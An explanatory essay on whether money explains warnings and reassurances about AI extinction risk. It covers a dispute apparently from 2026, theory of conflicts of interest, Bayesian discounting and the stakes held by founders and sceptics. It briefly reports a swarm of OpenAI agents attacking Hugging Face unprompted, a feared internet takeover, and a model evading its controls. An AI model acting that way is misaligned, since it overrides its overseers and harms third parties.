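# Does money explain who worries about extinction from AI?

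## The accusation and the people it concerns

Several of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Critics have long replied that people warn of extinction from AI because they gain financially from doing so (the warning-for-profit claim). Other critics make the opposite charge, that people dismiss the danger, soften it or stop mentioning it because they gain financially that way (the reassurance-for-profit claim). Both charges were already familiar by September 2026, when the argument over motives drew in the heads of the two best-known AI companies and the president of the United States.

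### The dispute of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and at its chief rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both companies, he wrote, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, and a self-improving system builds its own successor. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon added that his fears were not a "marketing stunt", evidently expecting that accusation.

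Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right about what many researchers at the two companies believe. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders took up Coxon's warning the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

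By Friday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking in similar terms. In the interview that Oreskovic wrote up, Altman called a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe unacceptable. He thought the industry could not push capabilities much further without better ways to monitor and align its models, and that it must not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried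 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access inside every leading AI company, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too.

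All this happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were each preparing an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the general public. On 27 September the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Its reporter, Garance Burke, suggested that the answer might be political goals before the November midterm elections and the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from the listings. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

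### Existential risk and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future, including outcomes in which people survive but never recover control of their own affairs. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of AI researchers that used similar wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Many serious harms, such as a biased hiring program, a wave of layoffs or a drone that kills the wrong people, are not existential.

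The dangers Amodei lists include loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In the magazine Undark in 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sorted extinction scenarios into two kinds. In one, an AI becomes conscious and sets out to destroy humankind. In the other, the world hands AI control of its infrastructure, defences and markets, then collapses in a run of unforeseen disasters. Calo thought both improbable. In this report, risk advocates are people who publicly argue that AI poses an existential risk, whether or not they work for an AI company. Sceptics are people who publicly argue that the risk is negligible or not worth acting on.

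Risk advocates often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Hubinger's is above 10% for the next decade. Alexander collects several more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, has given a range of 10% to 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a nonprofit for alignment research, spoke of even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, says about 80%.

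These figures are not directly comparable. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Christiano's depends on a level of technology and has no date. There is no record of past cases to compute them from, so they are judgments, and it is natural to ask what shapes them.

### Why companies that build AI warn about it

Amodei justifies building AI despite these numbers first by pointing to its benefits, above all in medicine. He says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his view, not building it would deprive people of those cures or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and so pushes its competitors to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

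Amodei (2026) returned to the question two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds the systems, which safeguards they put in place, how carefully they train a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If many companies and countries can build powerful AI, he argues, the danger remains even if one developer abstains, and a careful developer may reduce it.

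This reasoning makes commercial success part of the safety plan, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is earning money to make AI safer or using talk of safety to make a profit. Coxon complained that the plan had failed by its own standard, because the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom. He also notes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which is regulation that serves the regulated firms at the public's expense.

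### Three ways in which a warning could pay

The accusation took much of its current form in 2023. That March, some technology executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and industry researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

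Calo's article replied to that sentence. He wrote that it was fair to ask "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and offered two possible reasons. One was that "doomsaying is great marketing." If the public believes AI is powerful enough to end human existence, it will also believe that AI matters, and any business, agency or school without it will fear being left behind. Governments may likewise decide that investing too little or regulating too much would let China get there first.

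People were still making the advertising version of the accusation in 2026. Writing from the left in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* whether talk of killing all humans was more hype to draw in investment. Huamani reported that sceptics see the companies' warnings as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Alexander, who rejects every version of the claim that profit motivates the warnings, describes this one as a sales pitch that software clever enough to wipe out humanity must be clever enough for office work.

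Calo's other reason was that worry about extinction distracts from present harms such as error, bias, surveillance, lost jobs and the environmental damage from computing. Those harms are expensive to fix, and shareholders dislike the expense. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and some donations to university laboratories. A company would therefore prefer the public to worry about extinction, because responding to that worry would cost less.

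Critics on the left press this version of the accusation hardest. Lennard thinks it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again displacing discussion of present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that before 2023 official documents in Washington and Brussels used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating the AI Act to deal with them. The open letters followed, but none of the executives who had called for a moratorium observed one. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission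 was repeating the language of extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

Alexander thinks a different version is the most popular, in which frightened governments write rules that only large, well-connected companies can meet, shutting out everyone else. Its supporters agree on little else. On the left, *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. On the right, the best-known advocate is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council on science and technology.

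Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei had written in his plan that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own, and should stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace ordinary product liability, and questioned the independence of METR, the organisation Amodei had named as a possible outside evaluator (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). More broadly, according to Basu in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks attributes AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former officials of the Biden administration. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated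 "psyop" linked to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and run.

President Trump's accusation sounds like Sacks's, but he did not say that the companies would profit. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to the Associated Press story published as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sacks thinks the companies want rules because rules would help them, whereas Trump thinks the rules would ruin them and cannot see why they ask. Trump therefore calls the warnings fraudulent but does not, strictly, make the warning-for-profit claim.

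Many who make the accusation don't call anyone a liar. Calo believed most signatories of the 2023 statement were sincere. Lennard thinks the executives' real beliefs don't matter, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow, is preparing a share sale, and should not be the one to set the pace.

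### The reverse accusation

People suspected industries of paying for reassurance long before there was an AI industry. Kayser-Bril's main example is tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, a tactic that other industries copied. The nuclear power industry also played down the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident. Kayser-Bril finds it remarkable that AI executives, by contrast, talk up their product's dangers. Someone suspicious of the sceptics could use the same history to argue that the usual pattern still holds, and that we should look for it among people who say there is nothing to fear from AI.

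In the AI dispute, people tend to make this charge by pointedly setting someone's views beside their business ties. Alexander mentions in an aside that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. The Associated Press paired Trump's resistance to regulation with his deals with Silicon Valley firms, which tie the economy more closely to their success. Jensen Huang is another obvious target. He heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and he calls the risks overblown. On the day of the "hoax" posts, he took a call from Trump during a live interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm.

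Risk advocates can also face the charge if they soften their position. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), a report on Coxon's resignation, noted that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. A critic may think the company gave up an expensive promise under commercial pressure, even as its chief executive continues to warn about AI's risks.

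The two claims are compatible. Tighter rules might protect a leading AI company from smaller competitors, while a slower build-out would reduce a chipmaker's sales, so money could push the head of the AI company towards alarm and the head of the chipmaker towards calm. It could even push one person both ways, depending on the audience. Calo found it telling that Altman, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave Europe if EU regulations became too burdensome.

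## What it would mean for money to explain a belief

Both accusations begin with a stake, meaning any financial interest that depends on how well AI companies do, such as shares, a salary, a fund holding or an expected grant. The accuser notices that someone's opinion about extinction suits their stake and concludes that the money produced the opinion. Sometimes it did, but a stake and an opinion can also go together for other reasons, and an opinion produced by money can still be correct.

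### Conflict of interest

This situation is usually called a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of research on software that processes human language, quotes a definition that Michael Davis and Andrew Stark published in 2001. A person has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have a special interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise" of that judgment. The interest need not be money. Any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion counts if it tends to make the person's judgment less reliable than it would normally be.

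People often overlook that a conflict of interest requires someone to be exercising judgment on another's behalf. Someone selling a chatbot isn't doing that for the customer, and the customer knows it. If a government appoints the same person to advise it on the safety of chatbots, that person has a conflict of interest. The heads of AI companies are harder to classify. Their formal duty is to the company, but legislators and reporters consult them as experts on the danger, and the public relies on their answers.

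Neither condition requires that the interest has done any harm. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for American medicine, distinguishes a doctor's primary interests, which include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research, from secondary ones such as income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Under its definition, a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment, whether or not it does. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, although ambition may corrupt just as much. According to the chapter, finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it.

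Bosten and Kleinberg apply the idea literally and count every paper with at least one author at a company as conflicted. By that count, 27.65% of the 58,687 papers they examined had a conflict, and in 2024 more than a third did. They do not conclude that a third of the field's results are wrong. Philosophers still argue over how to define a conflict of interest. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, says a clear definition is elusive and offers a new one, which also centres on the threat to good judgment.

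Bias, by contrast, is an actual distortion of someone's judgment, and it can arise without money. A researcher who has predicted disaster for twenty years, for example, may find it painful to be wrong. Corruption is knowingly selling a decision or opinion that one owes to others. Lying is saying what one believes to be false. An adviser with a conflict of interest may give excellent advice, a biased adviser may be honest, and an official who takes a bribe to approve a safe product may never lie.

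Much of the worry about conflicts of interest concerns honest people. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, point to medical studies in which financial incentives biased doctors who reported that they were unaffected, and stress that such bias need not mean a lack of integrity. Disclosure, the standard remedy, can also backfire, because listeners sometimes trust an adviser more for having declared an interest, and the adviser may then feel free to exaggerate. Hagendorff and Meding still recommend disclosure, and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of more than 10,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019.

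### Four ways a stake and an opinion come to go together

Suppose that people who own AI shares and people who don't hold different views about extinction. The difference could have arisen in at least four ways.

One possibility is that people deliberately misstate their beliefs for financial gain. For example, a founder might privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand but tell a parliamentary committee that it is one in ten, because she wants a licensing law that her smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with.

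Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, often without noticing, so that it supports the conclusion one wants. For example, an engineer whose shares in an AI company will pay off his mortgage might read two papers on whether people can control advanced AI. He spends an evening looking for errors in the alarming paper but accepts the reassuring one after reading only the abstract. He sincerely believes that he has looked into the matter. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) reports experiments suggesting that ties to an interested party readily sway people's judgments.

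In a selection effect, the opinion comes first and determines who takes or keeps a financial stake. Suppose two friends get the same job offer from an AI company. The one who fears extinction turns it down, and the one who finds the fear silly accepts. Five years later, the friend who accepted is rich and the other is not, but the money has not changed either friend's mind. At a company known for its safety research, the friend who fears extinction could be the one who accepts.

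A financial stake and an opinion can also have a common cause. A student in 2012 might become convinced that machines will outthink people within her lifetime, and for that reason both buy shares in a chipmaker and start giving talks about the danger. She would have given the same talks without the shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* includes overlooking a common cause among the familiar mistakes about causation.

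Money explains the engineer's belief, but not the founder's, the friends' or the student's. It does explain what the founder says. Real careers can combine these histories. For example, a company may attract people who are already worried, and owning its shares may then make them more willing to believe that it has the problem under control.

Selection can also work on messages. In Kayser-Bril's account, executives noticed that talk of extinction worked and kept repeating it, which does not require anyone to lie or deceive themselves. A company can choose which of its sincere employees speak in public, and an investor can choose which sincere sceptic to fund. Money would then explain why the public hears an opinion so often, without explaining how anyone came to hold it.

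### Saying it, believing it and being right

People in this debate tend to confuse why someone says a thing, whether they believe it, and whether it is true. The invented founder says the risk is one in ten because saying so is profitable. She doesn't believe that figure, but it could still be right.

Pay, lobbying and the dates of public statements are evidence about why people speak. Private messages, anonymous answers and personal sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe. Whether the danger is real depends on the AI systems and on how people will use and control them.

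In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over claims about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Neither man's income can show who is right about those questions. Forecasts do leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning, however, because years may pass before any observation contradicts them. Koçak and her co-authors also caution that the reasons people give may not be the ones that led them to their opinion.

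### When a motive counts against a claim

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the support for it. In 1941 C. S. Lewis mocked a common version, which he called Bulverism. A debater who commits it assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining why he holds his belief.

Some facts about where a belief came from bear on whether to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because of a memory. The memory helps cause the belief and is also the ground for it. An engineer who becomes worried after watching a model evade its controls is in a similar position. A shareholding is different because it would push its owner towards the same conclusion whether or not the danger were real.

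Textbooks call it a circumstantial ad hominem when a critic attributes a position to self-interest instead of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is studies by industrialists finding that pollution from their factories is within the law. Critics may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock thinks the textbooks misdescribe what people do when they accuse others of bias. At a public talk on climate change, a Canadian government scientist claimed on a slide that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later asked him whether the point was to make the audience scrutinise the critics' arguments, and the scientist said that was exactly the point. Hitchcock accepts that it would be an error to treat bias as proof that a position is false, but he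 doubts that real accusers do this.

The AI dispute gives him mixed support. Calo argued that the extinction scenarios were improbable and asked separately why companies were promoting them. Trump called the danger a hoax and the opposition to AI a conspiracy in the same post, which encourages readers to treat the alleged conspiracy as proof that the danger isn't real.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the risk advocate Yampolskiy lists conflict of interest as one cause of scepticism. He compares the AI industry with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did, and quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. Yampolskiy also goes through the sceptics' arguments, so his case does not rest on motive alone. He calls the developers' conflict "unquestionable", which is fair for people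 judging their own products, but this does not show that the conflict produced their opinion. Sinclair's remark also applies to people whose salaries depend on finding a danger.

A speaker's motive matters most when the listener has to take the speaker's word, because the speaker's reliability is then a large part of the evidence. The speaker's income is irrelevant to an argument if the listener can check every step.

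Most people have to take much of the AI debate on trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they exchange, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. His rule about interests and biases is narrow. If a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other basis for preferring either, the layperson may trust the second expert more.

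Goldman supports the rule with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap has more than one possible explanation, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising.

Both sides of the AI dispute have interests at stake, so Goldman's rule often gives no answer. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks whether a layperson's situation is hopeless when every expert may be biased, and suggests that laypeople are usually in this situation. It is less hopeless if they can work out roughly how much each interest should count.

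### How much to discount

Probability theory offers a way to do that by treating the speaker's character and circumstances as evidence. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes this approach as part of a wider move away from calling all arguments about the speaker fallacies. The numbers that follow are invented.

A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, which in odds is 1 to 9. Someone then warns her about it. She needs two estimates: how likely this person would be to warn if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by it:

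odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

A speaker without a stake might warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. A warning from that speaker multiplies the odds of danger by 6, from 1 to 9 up to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. Someone who profits from warning is more likely to warn in either case, say with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and someone who loses by warning is less likely to, say with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02. For reassurance, the table below uses the same figures but swaps those for real and unreal danger.

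| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, speaker has no stake | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Warning, speaker gains by it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Warning, speaker loses by it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | about 63% |
| Reassurance, speaker has no stake | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | about 2% |
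| Reassurance, speaker gains by it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 | about 7% |
| Reassurance, speaker loses by it | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1/15 | under 1% |

The drops after a reassurance look small only because the listener's estimate started at 10%. If it had started at 50%, a sceptic with no stake would have lowered it to 14%, while one who profits from reassurance would have lowered it only to 40%.

The profitable warning still raises the probability a little. If the speaker would warn whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%, not go lower. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) applies this idea to how people learn from biased sources. It gives the example of a politician who has defended a string of his party's disastrous policies and now has to comment on one that succeeded. He will praise that one too, and this time he will be right. In this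 model, a completely biased source makes whichever claim suits its side, so the claim carries no information about the facts. The discount is the same whether the bias is deliberate or sincere.

Much of the disagreement about motives is therefore about the chance that this person would have warned even if there were no danger. In the profitable case, that chance was 0.6. If it were 0.3, the warning would raise the probability of danger to 25% instead of 14%.

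Which row a speaker belongs in matters just as much. AI companies' warnings belong in the second row if Sacks is right that the rules they ask for would help them, and in the third if Trump is right that the rules would ruin them. In the third row, their warnings deserve more belief than a neutral person's. Lawyers call such a warning a statement against interest, because the speaker would lose money or standing if people believed it. Young and de‐Wit's model likewise predicts that sources persuade more when they speak against their bias. But the speaker must really stand to lose something. A company loses little from a warning that leads only to workshops and white papers, and an employee who gives up money by speaking out may gain fame.

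The same person can appear in two rows, depending on what they say. When a chipmaker's chief executive calls the danger negligible, the listener's estimate falls only from 10% to 7%, but it would rise to 63% if he called the danger serious. When the head of a charity that raises money by warning of the danger gives that warning, the listener's estimate rises from 10% to 14%, but it would fall below 1% if the charity's head said there was nothing to fear.

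Listeners can also reason in a circle. In Young and de‐Wit's model, the less plausible people find a claim, the more bias they attribute to whoever makes it. Someone who thinks extinction is absurd will see a warning as a sign of bad motives, and someone who thinks it likely will see a reassurance the same way. That inference can be reasonable, but the listener cannot then use the suspected motive as further evidence that the claim is false without independent evidence of the motive.

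Agreement between speakers is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Two independent speakers without stakes would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 80%. If the second merely repeats the first, her estimate should stay at the 40% she reached after hearing the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their number adds no evidence. Colleagues at one company are only partly independent, since they share an employer and often a reading list. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, for instance when researchers habitually overstate their evidence to protect their funding. An outsider who asks other experts in that field for a second opinion will encounter the same bias.

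### Observations that would separate the explanations

Replacing the invented numbers with better ones requires observations that the four explanations predict differently. Patterns across many people will usually be more informative than attempts to judge one person's motives, which the National Academies' committee thought could seldom be reliable. The tests also have to be the same for risk advocates and sceptics.

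If money made people worried or calm about AI, that attitude should appear or grow after they gain a financial stake. An opinion on record years before there was anything to gain suggests selection or a common cause. The relevant date is when a gain became a realistic prospect, because people can position themselves early. People can also start to exaggerate an old and sincere belief once exaggeration pays, so comparing what they said at different times is useful, as well as finding when they first said it.

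**Differences between people with and without a stake.** If profit drives the warnings, people who gain by warning should be more worried than equally knowledgeable people who gain nothing, and if it drives reassurance, those who gain by reassuring should be calmer. Neither gap would prove that profit is the cause, because selection would produce it too. If a common cause explains the gap, it should shrink or vanish among people who expect equally powerful AI. Anonymous surveys help to detect misstatement, because someone who is lying for gain has less reason to lie in them, while a motivated reasoner will give the same answer as in public. Finding no gap would not rule out an effect of money, since a stake that pulls some people towards alarm and others towards calm could leave the average unchanged.

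**Change after someone gains or loses a stake.** Following the same people over time rules out many of the differences between people as explanations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a study of this kind, comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. If motivated reasoning is at work, opinions should drift towards the new interest and perhaps back again once it has gone. If people are deliberately misstating their views, their public remarks should change while their private ones stay the same. If selection or a common cause explains the link, neither gaining nor losing a stake should change opinions. But people often leave a job because they have already changed their minds, so when someone resigns and then issues a warning, the change of opinion may have led them to give up the money. Experiments that assign a stake at random avoid this problem, though their stakes are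 small.

**Costly action.** Someone who only pretends to hold a belief should be unwilling to lose money over it. Giving up equity (shares or rights to shares, often a large part of an AI employee's pay), delaying a profitable product and backing a law that binds one's own company all cost more than giving an interview. A sceptic could show similar commitment by accepting full legal liability for a catastrophe that he says will not happen. Such acts are strong evidence against deliberate misstatement but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people who have deceived themselves are sincere and may also give up money. A refusal to give up money is harder to interpret, because someone who accepts Amodei's argument that careful companies reduce the danger by staying in the race has a sincere reason to keep a well-paid job, and an insincere colleague would keep it too.

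## Who holds which financial interests

The largest fortunes in this dispute, among both risk advocates and sceptics, are stakes that gain value when customers buy more AI, but new rules or a slowdown would not affect all of these stakes in the same way. Other people receive salaries or grants that would end if nobody took the danger seriously.

### Shares in the companies that warn

Outsiders could only guess how much of Anthropic its founders owned until 26 October 2026, when the company published its S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from the filing's ownership table that each of the seven held about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, on 30 September. Together they held roughly 10%.

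Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, which made Dario Amodei's holding worth about $20 billion. It had been worth $14.2 billion that spring, when investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in a private round. *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* (Varghese, 2026) put the seven founders' combined holdings at $139 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on their second, a fall that cut the paper value of Amodei's holding by about $2 billion.

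The ownership table omits Benjamin Mann, who has been with Anthropic since its founding, and ordinary employees such as Evan Hubinger. Daniela Amodei's entry includes about 264,500 options and share awards that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, and are worth at most $22 million at the offering price. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

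The seven founders have each promised 80% of their shares to charity, which comes to $112 billion in total at the offering price. Amodei set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it in the S-1, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force and no settled dates, amounts or recipients.

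If the founders keep their pledge in full, each would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge would reduce their personal stake but leave it very large. A founder who cares about the causes that will receive the other $16 billion also has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and that can bias a person's reasoning as easily as the desire for personal wealth. The founders would also lose little power. Through a special share that carries no right to profits, they jointly cast 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each keeps a say in those votes even after giving away up to 98% of his or her shares.

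The main check on them is a trust that chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", so some of the people with power over the company are supposed to have no stake in its share price.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees have smaller stakes of the same kind. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of them will become millionaires as they sell their shares. About half take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one if they joined early and one for one if they joined later. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

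Hardly any of these people could sell their shares immediately. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, for a little under $2 billion. The company had named all seven founders as possible sellers, but together they sold at most 1.4% of their holdings. A lockup, an agreement not to sell for a set period, binds most other holders for up to 180 days and the founders for up to a year, though some of their shares are released about halfway through. Anyone hoping to raise the share price with frightening talk would have to keep it high for months before selling.

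Anthropic's share price depends first of all on its revenue, which reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the business plan centers on self-improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A slowdown across the industry would leave Anthropic with those bills and less to sell. Rules that hurt its competitors more than Anthropic could raise the share price, so a shareholder can have reason to fear one regulation and welcome another.

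Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, complains that the filing mentions it only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to look as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, Anthropic softened its warning in the document where it was most directly asking for money. That counts somewhat against the view that talk of extinction is a pitch to shareholders, and gives some support to the claim that companies offer reassurance for profit.

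Several of Anthropic's first backers were also risk advocates. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and later co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (November 2026) reported that the investment had made him a billionaire. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on the most powerful models. A moratorium would have hurt Anthropic, so this request went against his financial interest.

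Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) has granted. The couple have since donated their Anthropic shares, so they no longer profit personally if the price rises, although a charity that holds donated shares does.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that he controlled investments worth at least $2.8 billion in more than 400 companies, some of which did business with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff do hold equity, and in October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

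### Chips, venture funds and start-ups

Jensen Huang's stake is the simplest on the sceptical side. He held a little under 4% of Nvidia, or roughly 900 million shares, according to its 2025 proxy statement, which is sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. Each $1 rise in the share price is worth about $900 million to him. His job was briefly in doubt in November 2026, until Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him as chief executive. The Nasdaq index jumped about 6% on that news on 23 November, but Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%, so good news for Nvidia doesn't always raise its customers' share prices.

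Huang has an obvious financial interest in calm. But if talk of extinction advertised AI, as Ryan Calo suggested, it would advertise the chips too. Anyone who explains both Amodei's alarm and Huang's calm by money has to explain why this advertising would benefit only Amodei. Regulation is a possible answer, since a licensing law that shielded a leading developer from competitors would not similarly protect its chip supplier.

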